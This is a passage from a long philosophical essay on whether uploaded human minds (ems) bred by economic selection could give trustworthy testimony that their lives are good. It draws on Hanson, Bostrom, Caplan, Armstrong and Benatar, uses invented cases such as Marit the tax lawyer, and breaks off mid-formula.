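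An employer could copy a trained em as often as there was hardware to run her. When Gizmodo asked Hanson what such workers would earn, he said the wage for each job would fall to the sum of three costs: running the hardware, training the em (divided by the number of trained copies), and whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of job. Suppose a lawyer's hardware costs 100 units a day, and her training cost 50,000 units and stays useful for 1,000 days. If there is only one of her, her wage has to include 50 units a day for training. If there are 1,000 copies, each wage has to include only 0.05. With an extra payment of 5 units, the wage falls from 155 to about 105. The book's figure is less extreme. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly four times the cost of hardware once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for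 jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

Copying also means that most of the work goes to copies of a few people. If one lawyer is slightly better than the rest, employers can fill every legal job with copies of her. Hanson thinks that most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 people, and that ems would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions.

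An em who earns little more than her rent has to work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours a day as she experiences it, or 84 hours a week. Hanson once asked readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, who had worked about eighty hours a week for a year or more what they had given up to do it. Much of the work would go to "spurs", copies that a worker makes at the start of a day and that retire or end that same day. Typical ems would run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, so they would experience the whole era as a millennium or more, although Hanson expects it to last only a year or two by the calendar.

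According to Alexander's account of the book, uploaded workers, or ems, would like their work mainly because employers would mostly copy people who already enjoy hard work. Hanson also expects successful ems to be conscientious, agreeable and not neurotic, because such people get more done, and he says that productive people are happier.

The last part of Hanson's wage formula shows how few willing people an employer needs. Suppose only ten of 1,000 scanned people would accept these hours at this wage, and employers fill a million jobs with copies of those ten. If the other 990 live on their savings, the share of people who accept the terms rises from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. This could take an afternoon, whereas the leisure-lovers in Ivo's society took several generations to become a minority, but in both cases the majority changes without anyone changing their mind.

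Hanson doesn't claim his analysis is certain. Alexander quotes his estimate that it will be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if its main assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent whether they hold or not.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Hanson's ems remain recognisably human, but Bostrom had described two futures in 2004 in which competition takes much more away.

In the first, uploads hand over their own faculties to stay competitive. An upload stops doing arithmetic because she can buy time on a specialist module to do her accounts. Then she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and later an executive module that scans her goals and runs her life accordingly. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so others outcompete them. Bostrom concedes that modules may work well only when engineers fit them to each other, in which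 case the most efficient bundle might still be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect this. If none of the winning bundles is conscious, the result is a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit.

Workers in the other scenario are conscious, but they have nothing except work. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport among the things people enjoy for their own sake. People have these tastes because they helped our ancestors reproduce. He argues that these tastes may not stay useful, and that the fittest life might be endless drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

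Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that uploads will need to joke and dance to show off, as people partly do now. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. An upload who wanted to prove her abilities could hire an auditor to inspect her mind, just as lenders now check a customer's bank statements instead of judging wealth by a watch. Display can also be worthless in itself, as in the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

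Hanson and Bostrom disagree mostly about how much anyone could alter a mind. Hanson thinks brains are so complex that engineers would find only a limited set of tweaks, so ems would keep the main human capacities and at most lose some of their interest in things like art, sex and parenting. Alexander expects the changes to go further, with employers adopting the equivalent of stimulant drugs without the side effects, and then devices that control a worker's feelings of reward.

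Calling preferences adaptive is a weak objection to the outsourcing future. The upload has a good reason for each step, and nobody deceives her. But by the end she has outsourced the faculties she could have used to judge whether to continue, and there may be nobody left whose preferences could have adapted. Anyone who endorses whatever values our descendants reach by their own choices seems to have to endorse this outcome too, unless they add that somebody must remain to hold those values.

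Bostrom's objection to the drudgery scenario doesn't depend on the workers' opinion of their lives either, because he objects to how much of value the world would lack. Hanson's ems are harder to dismiss, since they are conscious, keep some leisure and would say they are glad to be ems.

### "On Disowning Descendants"

Hanson knows that many readers will dislike the ems. In his blog post *On Disowning Descendants*, he compares these readers to parents who are thinking of disowning a child. A father might want to disown his son for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. Hanson thinks the father should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of his core values or an opinion he picked up in support of something deeper. The father would also be wise to study his son's life and opinions before deciding.

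Hanson says that foragers often strongly criticised the farmers they lived beside, and that farmers did the same to industrial society. He argues that since we would advise those critics to look at our lives in some detail before rejecting us, we should do the same for the ems. He wants readers to see what ems enjoy and take pride in, and to hear how they would criticise us. But he concedes that a reader who does all this and still wants to disown the ems may be acting on her core values, and that he can't confidently tell her she is wrong.

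Hanson expects most ems to take their identity from their job, their team and their closest colleagues, so an em lawyer would probably be proud of a well-run case. She might think us lazy for taking two days off a week, and wasteful for letting an average surgeon operate when a better one exists. She might find us sentimental about death, because when she makes a copy to do an afternoon's work and the copy ends, she thinks of it as an afternoon she has chosen not to remember.

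Hanson expects ems to spend their leisure in virtual worlds of great beauty and comfort, which may surprise readers who picture a sweatshop.

Alexander admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of people who are happy working all the time. But he points out that *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment, and that people value more than material security. He asks whether someone may admit that his values are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them no matter what. He is annoyed by people who approve in advance of whatever values the future brings, because they usually imagine values only slightly more progressive than their own. He credits Hanson with describing a future that would upset even them.

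The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and critic of Hanson's, joked on Econlib that Hanson suffers from "sweet grapes", because he tries to convince readers that they will like the future once they have it. A reader who believes she can't stop the ems from coming may decide that their arrival will be good, much as the fox decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Adaptation can therefore distort the judgement of those who hear the testimony as well as those who give it.

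The contented em is still a prediction, and it rests largely on the assumption that employers will pick people who like work. The value of an em's testimony that she is content would therefore depend on how she came to give it, which could happen in at least three ways.

### Employers copy only the willing

Marit is a tax lawyer who plays the cello. In the simplest case, she loved tax law long before anyone scanned her brain. A firm makes a thousand copies of her, and they all say they love their work. Her wants haven't changed to fit her options, so, as with Ivo, the objection that her preferences are adaptive fails.

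Her testimony is still weak evidence about anyone else. Our World in Data's comparison of what people in rich and poor countries say about their living standards was informative because nobody had picked the people in poor countries for their tolerance of poverty. Employers would pick ems for a similar trait.

It is also unclear what willing people have agreed to. In *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's post on the chapter about uploads in Nick Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that some people would agree to copying with hardly any assurances, because they don't identify with their copies and so don't care what happens to them. If such a person signs the form, the copy wakes up at a desk remembering the signing but not wanting to be there. The firm will stop copying that person if the copy works badly, but it has no reason to stop if the copy works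 well and hates the job.

So selection for output produces love of work only to the extent that love of work makes people productive. Hanson thinks it does. But Fortune (2015) reports that one definition of workaholics is people who overwork because of inner pressure and get little enjoyment from it, and that many workaholics have lower wellbeing. The reading group's post lists as an open question whether happiness would help ems work harder. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why employers wouldn't just copy humble workaholics with little personal life. If an em like that said she loved her work, the main reason might be that she tends to say what her employer wants to hear.

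Even an honest and cheerful em could mislead us. Alexander describes a firm that gives one em a holiday every day. Each morning the firm makes 1,000 copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of nearly constant holidays and goes to work in good spirits. If asked about her life, she will describe the holidays, although only about one in a thousand of the days that she and her copies live through is a holiday. Her wants haven't adapted and she isn't lying, but her memories are a very unrepresentative sample of the life the firm has arranged for her and her copies. This undercuts her report as thoroughly as adaptation could.

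### A worker's wants shift unnoticed

Suppose instead that Marit loved the cello more than the law when the firm first ran her. Over twenty subjective years she has less and less time to play and begins to find music rather dull, and by the end she says she has never needed anything but her work. She thinks she outgrew the cello, but her interest faded because she had no time for it, and she would probably be dismayed to hear this. Here the charge of adaptation holds, for the reason Colburn gave in the case of the fox. The influence on her worked only because she didn't know about it.

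Employers could also cause the shift directly. Alexander worries about bosses who control their workers' feelings of reward, which he thinks would be a more abject condition than slavery. In a post on Econlib (2016), Caplan recalls that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them docile, and says that brain emulation would be a quicker way to do the same. If Marit's firm has turned up her pleasure in tax law without telling her, she is the victim of a deliberate act. Williams's test also applies, because the firm can't justify its power over her by citing contentment that it produced.

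The firm then makes a million copies of Marit as she is now, and each remembers outgrowing the cello. None of them ever lost an interest in music, since each began to exist after the interest had gone. But each copy has Marit's reasons and her false explanation, so if learning the truth would shake her opinion, it would shake every copy's too. In Ivo's society, the share of people with an adaptive preference fell as selection went on, but among ems a single hidden shift could leave almost a whole profession with such a preference.

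Ems could detect such shifts in a way that people cannot. Hanson thinks they could afford to save an archive copy of themselves every few minutes. Bostrom suggests, in a note to his 2004 paper, that an upload who plans to change herself could appoint a copy as overseer, with the power to reverse the change if the copy thinks it was for the worse. Marit's friends could start up an archived Marit from her first year at the firm and show her what the current Marit has become. Her verdict would not be final, because the walker who came to love the river by learning about herons might also have surprised her earlier self, and she had not adapted. But an earlier Marit who heard the whole history could at least say whether she accepts "I outgrew it" as a description.

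But somebody has to pay for the hardware that runs the archived Marit, and the firm would gain nothing from the check.

### A worker edits her wants to avoid deletion

In the last case, Marit knows what is happening. Several rival lawyers have removed their interest in music and now work two more hours a day. The firm tells her it will keep her only if she does the same. Without a job she can't pay her rent, and an em who can't pay stops running. She thinks about it for a week and makes the edit. Afterwards she says she loves her work and misses nothing, and if people ask why she doesn't play any more, she tells them all of this.

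Most accounts of adaptive preference give no grounds for objecting to this case. Colburn's objection to covert influence doesn't apply, because nothing is covert. The worker removed her interest in music in general, so her ranking fits her reasons and meets Bovens's condition. She identifies with her love of work, which meets Bruckner's standard. Elster might even count the edit as character planning, since she made it openly and on purpose.

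Yet she did it under threat. A woman who hands her purse to a robber also acts deliberately, after weighing her options correctly, and nobody thinks the robber may keep it. But the robber's victim still wants her purse. If the firm repents and offers to restore Marit's love of music, she will probably say no, because the change she made under threat also removed her reasons to want it back or to complain about losing it.

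We can't judge whether the edit was good for her from her present contentment, since any edit that worked would have produced it. What she thought beforehand is more useful. Suppose she rated a life with both law and music at 10, a life of law alone at 6 and deletion at 0. Then her choice was sensible, but she still lost something. After the edit she rates the life of law alone at 10, and anyone who had only that rating would conclude that she had lost nothing.

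Zimmerman would ask whether she was building her character or abnegating herself, meaning getting rid of wants only because her options had shrunk. The wish to stay alive is her own, so in one sense her own values guided the edit. One way to tell may be to ask what she would have done if someone else had been paying her rent. If she had long thought the cello a distraction and would have removed her interest in it anyway, the threat made no difference. If she would have kept the interest, the threat explains the edit. With ems it might be possible to find out, because her friends could restore a copy from before the threat, guarantee its rent, and see what it chose.

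The case is harder still when nobody makes a threat like the firm's. Suppose 100 independent lawyers compete for 90 posts, and clients hire whoever works longest. While all of them keep their outside interests, each has a 90 per cent chance of a post. Any one of them can guarantee herself a post by editing out those interests, and once the others have done so, anyone who hasn't is certain to lose. When all 100 have edited, each has a 90 per cent chance again, and nobody cares about music. Like the ten families who turned to farming in the valley, each lawyer does what is best for her given what the others are doing, and they all end up worse off by the standards they had at the start. Copying makes this worse, because clients could fill all 90 posts with copies of the first lawyer to edit.

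Enoch's test discounts a preference that an injustice has shaped. It clearly applies to the firm's threat, but whether it applies to the 100 lawyers depends on whether they could have prevented the race. Hanson's forecast assumes that ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Bostrom discusses taxing uploads that outsource their faculties and subsidising those that keep them, so that a fuller kind of life remains economically viable. He thinks one city or country couldn't keep up such a policy for long, because rivals without the tax would outgrow it. A tax on this kind of editing could work the same way. If the lawyers' whole world could have imposed one and didn't, they would have a complaint like the one Young makes on Sandy's behalf, but if it couldn't, they were unlucky.

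How often ems would face a choice like Marit's depends partly on whether they can leave. Hanson points out that slavery would bring an owner little profit when wages are near subsistence. In the example above, an owner who kept everything the lawyer earned beyond her upkeep would gain about 5 units a day. In *The Future of Slavery*, he adds that slaves have usually been a minority even where slavery was common, and were about 10 per cent of people in the Roman Empire. Caplan (2016), by contrast, expects a large majority of ems to be slaves in effect, because neither most people nor the law would regard ems as human. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson says the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with threats of pain. Caplan answers that those people can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't, worked in fear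 of death and produced a bomb quickly.

Even a free em might have only a limited way out. She could retire by running very slowly. In Alexander's example, running at normal speed for a year costs $100, so running at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents, and $10 in savings at 1 per cent interest would pay for it indefinitely. So if Marit has saved a tenth of a year's rent, she can refuse the edit without being deleted. But this only makes the threat milder, because if the em era lasts two calendar years, she will experience only about seventeen hours of it, and Hanson says he can tell us little about what comes afterwards.

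Marit's values after the edit have some forms of standing but not others. Her contentment is no evidence that she lost nothing. She is still entitled to be left alone, since restoring her love of music against her will would be another imposition, and she could lose the job that keeps her running. But nobody has much reason to welcome a profession full of people like her, because before the edit each of them would have preferred to keep what she removed.

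But an observer would need the history to see this. The firm will keep copying the edited Marit, and in time its best lawyers may all be her copies, who look just like people who always loved the law. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history, which would show where in the line of copies the edit occurred.

### Workers without hunger or pain

Calling ems deprived may seem wrong, however they came to love their work. Caplan quotes Hanson as saying that poor ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or sudden death. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and since nearly all ems would be poor, poverty would not bring the humiliation it brings in a rich society. Sen's widows, by contrast, lacked food and medical care. If Khader's first condition for an adaptive preference is that it conflicts with basic flourishing, the preferences of an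 em with a comfortable virtual house and an absorbing job might not meet it.

In the comments on the reading group's post, Hanson argues that being poor is different from being a slave, and that ems would live in surroundings we would call luxurious. Another commenter replies that comfort would last only as long as it didn't distract from work, since ems indifferent to comfort would outcompete the others. Hanson answers that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

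The claim that ems need not suffer also doesn't establish that they won't. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain to make them work harder, and he thinks employers would have to carry out the threat to make it credible. Hanson replies that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work. If Hanson is right, ems may well be free of pain, but only because inflicting it wouldn't be useful to their employers.

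Nussbaum's list of capabilities also includes a life of normal length and the chance to play. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that digital minds need not fall ill or age, but they expect economic pressure to lead to "obsolete" minds being erased very often so that newer ones can run on the same hardware. If it is a great loss to die young when one could have lived long, they argue, such minds may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives. An em who thinks the ending of a copy is like forgetting an afternoon would not call it dying young. Whether an em's wish to live shows that her life is good is a separate question.

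Shulman and Bostrom also discuss minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that somebody press a certain red button at least once. Designers could also make such a mind want to have that preference, so that it endorsed what it wanted. It would be odd to call this mind deprived. Some philosophers would say that its preference is too unreasonable to count towards its wellbeing, as they say of a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on a lawn. That objection is to what the mind wants, so it would apply however the mind came to want it.

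"Deprived" seems to be the wrong word for a Marit who always loved the law more than anything else. Bostrom might regret that her world has so little music in it, but that would be a judgment about the world, and he needn't think that she is missing anything. The word does fit the Marit who removed her love of the cello to keep her job. She works the same hours in the same comfort as the first, but she rated her old life higher than this one while she could still compare them.

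## Uploaded minds that want to live whether or not they are happy

Tove is an uploaded bookkeeper in an imagined em economy. She is bored and low most days, and nothing outside work gives her much pleasure. Once a year her employer offers to stop running her, and she always refuses because she wants to go on living. Nobody threatened her or altered her mind, and she felt the same way as a child, so the tests that the fox's preference failed give no reason to doubt that the wish is hers. It is less clear whether her wish shows that her life is good for her. If employers mostly copied minds like Tove's, nearly everyone might want to live even though hardly anyone was happy.

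### Who accepts a low wage

Hanson (1994) expected something close to this long before he wrote his book about ems. *If Uploads Come First* imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find its life "worth living", which it could if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. With wages well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy had to start out in debt for its own hardware.

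Each upload therefore has a minimum income at which she would allow copies, and whoever has the lowest minimum keeps copying after the others have stopped. Suppose three equally good lawyers have minimums of 80, 50 and 20 units a year, hardware costs 15, and the wage starts at 100. All three make copies, and the wage falls. The first lawyer stops at 80 and the second at 50, while the third continues until the wage is close to 20, by which time almost every lawyer is a copy of her.

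Hanson grants that few people who would make productive uploads today would work for bare subsistence. He thinks this wouldn't limit copying for long, because the values of the few most extreme uploads would soon dominate. Investors would speed this up by lending to people with extreme and pliable values, since those people would be the most likely to repay. He mentions, without advocating either, that someone might use drugs or even torture to change an upload's values, but he suspects that ordinary human variety would be enough. He concludes that most uploads would quickly come to value life "even when life is hard or short".

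He doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who made copies just because they liked having many would do well at first, then lose out to lineages that invested their money better. He also argues that a fall in wealth per copy wouldn't be bad by the uploads' own standards, because they would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. But the lawyer makes that choice before anyone has lived on the lower wage. The copy will remember choosing and will probably share her idea of what makes a life worth living, though she may have guessed wrongly about how that life would feel.

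An upload who values a hard life might judge that it is good, or she might just want to live, whatever the life is like. Low wages favour anyone who accepts them, for either reason.

### Armstrong's objection and Hanson's reply

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who has written about the risks of advanced technology, objected to the future that Hanson forecast because of the kind of mind he thought it would favour. Uploads who didn't much want to live or who held out for better pay would drop out. Those who remained would love life and accept wages just high enough to keep them running. Their happiness would matter only if it affected their work. They would also often die against their wishes. With wages at subsistence, a few jobs that paid slightly less than expected would leave an upload unable to pay for her hardware. If she charged extra to insure herself, she would lose the work to someone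 who didn't.

Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had a life not worth living. If so, Hanson argued, Armstrong must see people like himself as rare exceptions, and might wonder whether his own life justified his ancestors' suffering. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson reminds readers who find near-subsistence wages frightening that almost every animal, and almost every human until a few hundred years ago, lived on the equivalent. He also told Armstrong that any competitive world contains a lot of death if the word is used broadly enough, and that how much terror individuals feel depends on their psychology and how they think about death. He suspected that Armstrong mostly wanted to stop change so that people like Armstrong would stay in charge.

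Armstrong answered that he would rather people in the past had lived better lives than that more people had lived. He said he would welcome a future without mathematicians, academics, men or white people, and without any copy of himself, if that were necessary to avoid the Malthusian one. He objected to a world with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain.

Hanson's reply seems to confuse whether lives are worth living with which world is better. Someone can think a medieval peasant's life was well worth living and still prefer a world with half as many peasants who ate twice as well. When someone else pressed Hanson to compare the em world with life now, he said that ems would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. Armstrong could accept those numbers and still disagree, because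 he cares more about how good lives are than about how many there are. But Hanson's reply is still a problem for anyone who calls ems' lives bad just because they are poor, since most lives in history would be bad by the same standard.

Hanson's answer also assumes that the ems' lives would be worth living, and much of the evidence for that is that they would want to live. One person in the discussion similarly argued that Armstrong presumably thought his own life worth living, since he was still alive. A translator found this unconvincing. The translator had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and no plans to die, but couldn't say whether the good had outweighed the bad over 56 years. If anyone had proposed creating a second person to live the same life, the translator would have asked why on earth they wanted to.

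Wanting to go on living is different from thinking that a life like one's own should start. If uploads decide for themselves whether to be copied, their choice depends on whether they think another such life should start. An uploaded translator would leave no copies, and neither would Tove if she clung to her own life but wouldn't wish it on anyone else. Hanson predicts that selection will weaken one kind of clinging. An upload who can't bear the thought of a copy running out of money and being "evicted" from its hardware will turn down risky but profitable chances to copy herself, while uploads who don't mind such endings will take them. The most common mind might therefore be keen to have more lives like its own and fairly relaxed about any one of them ending, which would make the deaths less dreadful than Armstrong feared but would not make the lives happier.

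### What the answers show after copying

The uploads' testimony has some value as evidence when selection begins. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 uploads, 500 have good lives and 500 have bad ones. When asked whether life is worth living, 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second say yes. An employer then copies only those who said yes and stops running the rest. That leaves 450 uploads with good lives and 150 with bad ones, so the share with good lives has risen from 50 to 75 per cent.

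Now suppose that every copy inherits the disposition to say yes, so asking again removes nobody. The table shows the population as it doubles twice and then conditions worsen, turning two thirds of the good lives bad.

| Stage | Good lives | Bad lives | Share of lives that are good | Share who say life is worth living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any copying | 500 | 500 | 50% | 60% |
| After the employer keeps only those who say yes | 450 | 150 | 75% | 100% |
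| After two doublings | 1,800 | 600 | 75% | 100% |
| After hard times | 600 | 1,800 | 25% | 100% |

Someone who knew about the original question could still work out that three quarters of the survivors had good lives at that time. A new survey provides no further evidence about that proportion and would not reveal if it later changed. In the terms used earlier, the history of copying is an undercutting defeater for the new answers.

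The example makes the strong assumption that copies will say yes whatever happens to them. Real minds would probably vary. Suppose that 300 of the original 1,000 always say yes, 100 always say no, and 600 answer according to how their lives are going, with good and bad lives equally common in each group. Then, as before, 90 per cent of the uploads with good lives and 30 per cent of those with bad lives say yes. After the employer's question, the 300 uploads who always say yes remain, along with 300 who said yes because their lives were good.

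If every life then turns bad, those 300 honest uploads will say no, and the share of yeses will fall from 100 to 50 per cent, so a survey that week would be informative. But if the employer again keeps only those who say yes, the next survey will find 100 per cent, and the only minds left will be those whose answer never depended on how they were living. Even if conditions later improved, their yes would be no more informative than before. An outsider would therefore learn more from records of how many uploads refused copying, and when, than from any number of later endorsements.

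Looking instead at uploads' behaviour, such as whether they want more copies of themselves or faster hardware, helps less than it seems to. Uploads who don't want copies leave few, so the desire for copies has itself been selected for. It would also matter who decides whether an upload is copied. If an owner copies a bookkeeper without asking what she thinks of her life, she hasn't been selected for her opinion of it. Her answer would then be better evidence of whether her life is good than a free upload's, provided she dared to answer honestly.

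### Wanting and liking

Tove wants her life but doesn't enjoy it, and research on animals suggests that the brain handles wanting and enjoying separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses "wanting" for the pull that makes an animal pursue something and "liking" for the pleasure of having it. He measures liking by facial expressions, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in part of some rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar. In another experiment, an electric current to the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, though their faces showed no extra pleasure in the taste and, if anything, more disgust. Berridge and Terry Robinson think something similar happens in addiction,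 where people may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it any more.

These experiments support the idea that a change in the brain can strengthen wanting without strengthening liking, so selection could in principle do the same. They fall short of showing that a mind could want to live without enjoying life, because a rat's face is an indirect measure of pleasure, and the pull towards food lasts a moment, whereas a person's wish to live can be a considered judgement. Selection also needn't favour unhappy workers. Making a miserable worker happier doesn't seem to make her work less, so employers who could do it for free might as well. If it reduced output even slightly, employers who didn't do it would have the advantage.

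Even if Tove never enjoys anything, someone who thinks a good life is one in which people get what they want could say she is doing fine, since she wants to live and does. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and the user has a free supply for life. If a life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains, taking up the drug would improve almost anyone's life, which Parfit found very hard to believe. If Tove's wish to live is like that desire, satisfying it every day does little for her.

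But Tove might want to live for better reasons. Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that experience itself has positive value, whatever it is an experience of, so a life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good. On that view, she could be right to refuse her employer's offer despite her low mood, but she would refuse just as firmly if Nagel were wrong.

### Do people overrate their own lives?

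The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks nearly everyone is in something like Tove's position. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument rests partly on the claim that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, it is good that nobody is suffering on an uninhabited island, but not bad that nobody is enjoying themselves there.

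Benatar accepts that most people are glad to be alive, but he argues that this is poor evidence that their lives are good. People tend to remember good events more readily than bad ones, and most rate themselves as happier than average. They get used to misfortunes. They also compare their lives with other people's, so they overlook troubles that everybody shares, such as tiredness, hunger and minor aches. Benatar adds that evolution would have favoured such optimism, because people who thought badly of life would have been less likely to stay alive and have children.

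Critics can accept all of these biases and still reject Benatar's conclusion, because the biases show that people rate their lives too highly but not by how much. Suppose a woman rates her life at 4 on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 is neither good nor bad for her. If her rosy memory and her habit of overlooking small troubles add 2 points, her life is really worth 2, which is still worth having. Benatar's conclusion requires the biases to add more points than the rating itself for almost everyone. Some of what he calls bias may also make life better, since a person who forgets bad days quickly has more good ones. Comparison can also lower a rating when people compare themselves with others who are better off.

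Benatar has a good point that "Is your life worth living?" could mean "Is it worth continuing?" or "Was it worth starting?" He thinks the standard for ending a life is much higher than the standard for not starting one, because someone who already exists usually has an interest in going on. The translator's two answers fit this distinction exactly. The distinction makes Benatar's view easier to accept for people who have no wish to die, but it doesn't show that lives aren't worth starting.

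The strongest reason to trust people's ratings, at least roughly, is that they fall when things go wrong, as they do when people become disabled. That wouldn't happen if optimism swamped everything else. Heavily selected uploads couldn't give this reply to Benatar. If employers had kept only those who said yes in hard times, the uploads' ratings would no longer fall when things went wrong, and an upload who said life was good would be about as biased as Benatar thinks we are.

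### How much life people would trade to avoid poverty

Hanson's forecast also depends on how many people would accept a poor life before any selection takes place. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued that if large fractions of people would agree to have copies of themselves work for low wages, it would take little selection to fill the world with willing workers. Those workers would then be much like the rest of us, and their testimony would be nearly as informative as ours. Nobody has asked a large sample about being copied, but in *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked nearly 20,000 people whether they would accept poverty in exchange for a longer life, which is a similar question.

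The survey ran online in 2024 and 2025 in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined that they had a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years, chosen at random. A drug with no side effects was certain to give them 1 to 40 extra years, depending on the version. In one set of questions the drug would halve their household income for the rest of their lives, and in another it would leave them below a poverty line for their country. Ninety-two per cent had at least some interest in a free drug. The table shows how interest fell as the price rose.

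| Cost of the drug | Definitely interested | Not interested at all |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 8% |
| Half of household income | 26% | 27% |
| Life in poverty | 16% | 53% |

Decerf and colleagues use respondents' choices between particular numbers of years to estimate how much of a year's value a person loses by spending it in poverty. Someone who prefers 10 years at her present income to 15 in poverty must think that poverty takes away more than a third of a year's value, because 15 years at two-thirds of their value would equal 10 full years. If respondents gave future years the same weight as present ones, the average estimate across all of them was about 0.7 and the median was 0.95. Decerf and colleagues suggest 0.75 as a middle figure, at which four years in poverty are worth as much to a person as one year out of it.

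The median in the second wave, also 0.95, implies that fewer than half of those who would have taken the free drug would choose 44 years in poverty over 4 years at their present income. That seems extreme, and it may partly reflect how frightening the word "poverty" is to people who have never been poor. Respondents were mostly not poor, and richer ones were less willing to accept poverty. They may have underestimated life in poverty, as non-disabled people underestimate life with a disability. But showing some of them photographs of poor households in their own country made almost no difference. The median was lowest in Nigeria, the poorest country in the sample, at 0.64. Nigerians may know better what poverty is like, or they may have got used to it, as Sen thought the widows had.

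Two thirds of the respondents also thought that people in their country would rather be free from poverty and die at 50 than be poor and live to 75. That fits Armstrong's preference for better lives over more of them, though giving up years of one's own life is not the same as deciding that other people shouldn't exist. The results also can't show that poor lives are not worth living, because Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than being dead. At 0.75, a year in poverty is still worth a quarter of an ordinary one, so Hanson could argue that trillions of poor lives would add up to a large total value.

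The answers also depended on what the drug offered. About 10 percentage points more people accepted poverty to get the extra years when those years made up two thirds of the remaining life instead of one third. Informative answers should vary with the offer, and repeated copying could remove that variation. An employer who wanted uploads willing to live long, poor lives would have no reason to copy the 53 per cent who refused outright. The 16 per cent who were definitely interested were about 3,200 people in this sample alone, and Hanson thinks copies of about 1,000 people could do most of the work.

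## Descendants who value only having more descendants

Tove's wish to live spreads only because employers copy minds that agree to go on. A wish to have copies would spread more directly. In *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), Robin Hanson expects that if evolution continues for long enough, our descendants will knowingly want descendants above everything else. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

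Evolution roughly favours creatures that do whatever gives them the most descendants in the long run, though few of them know this. A thrush living in the kind of place where its ancestors lived behaves much as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. People can think more abstractly than thrushes, but Hanson thinks our wants are still a mess of habits and desires that we understand poorly.

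Habits can stop working when surroundings change. A taste for sugar helps a woman where sugar is scarce and harms her where it is plentiful. A woman who only wanted descendants would work out which food would help her have them in each place. Hanson argues that this single abstract aim will work better in varied and changing surroundings, and so will tend to spread.

Bostrom mentions less dramatic ways for people to catch up with modern conditions. They might evolve a strong dislike of contraception, or a culture that favours large families might spread. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, see high fertility as a divine blessing, and a 1953 study found that the average Hutterite woman had nine children. Hutterites plainly value other things as well, so a population can grow fast without valuing only descendants. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on conditions changing so often that simpler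 desires keep failing to produce many descendants.

Hanson doesn't think institutions would change the outcome. If a mob punishes anyone who breaks its norms, selection favours people who please the mob. If a world government decides who may have children, selection favours people who can win its favours, whether voters or a dictator control it. In both cases, people would please others only as a means to having descendants. In a note he added to the post, Hanson allows that under some arrangements the people with the most descendants might also do best by some other set of values, but he thinks such an arrangement would be hard to maintain.

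Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete describes similar but cruder beings, which he calls "locusts". They want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no further use for the resources. He came to regret the name because it suggests pests, and considered "power maximizer" instead. Unlike the descendants Hanson describes, locusts would not be sorry to waste a galaxy that could support their great-grandchildren.

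### What selection does to patience

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled how natural selection acts on people's preferences. In their model, the size of the population depends on its resources. When selection has finished, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given those resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

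An idea in Rogers's *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* helps explain the result. Suppose a family that eats one sack of grain less this winter loses as many descendants, on average, as it would gain from three extra sacks in ten years' time. Families that insist on four later sacks turn down trades that would give them more descendants, and families content with two accept trades that leave them with fewer. Selection stops changing people's patience only when they are indifferent between one sack now and exactly three later. The rate at which they will trade present for future grain then equals the rate at which the trade leaves their number of descendants unchanged.

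Applied to whole generations, this gives the result that people act as if they were maximizing

u(c₀) + u(c₁) + u(c₂) + …

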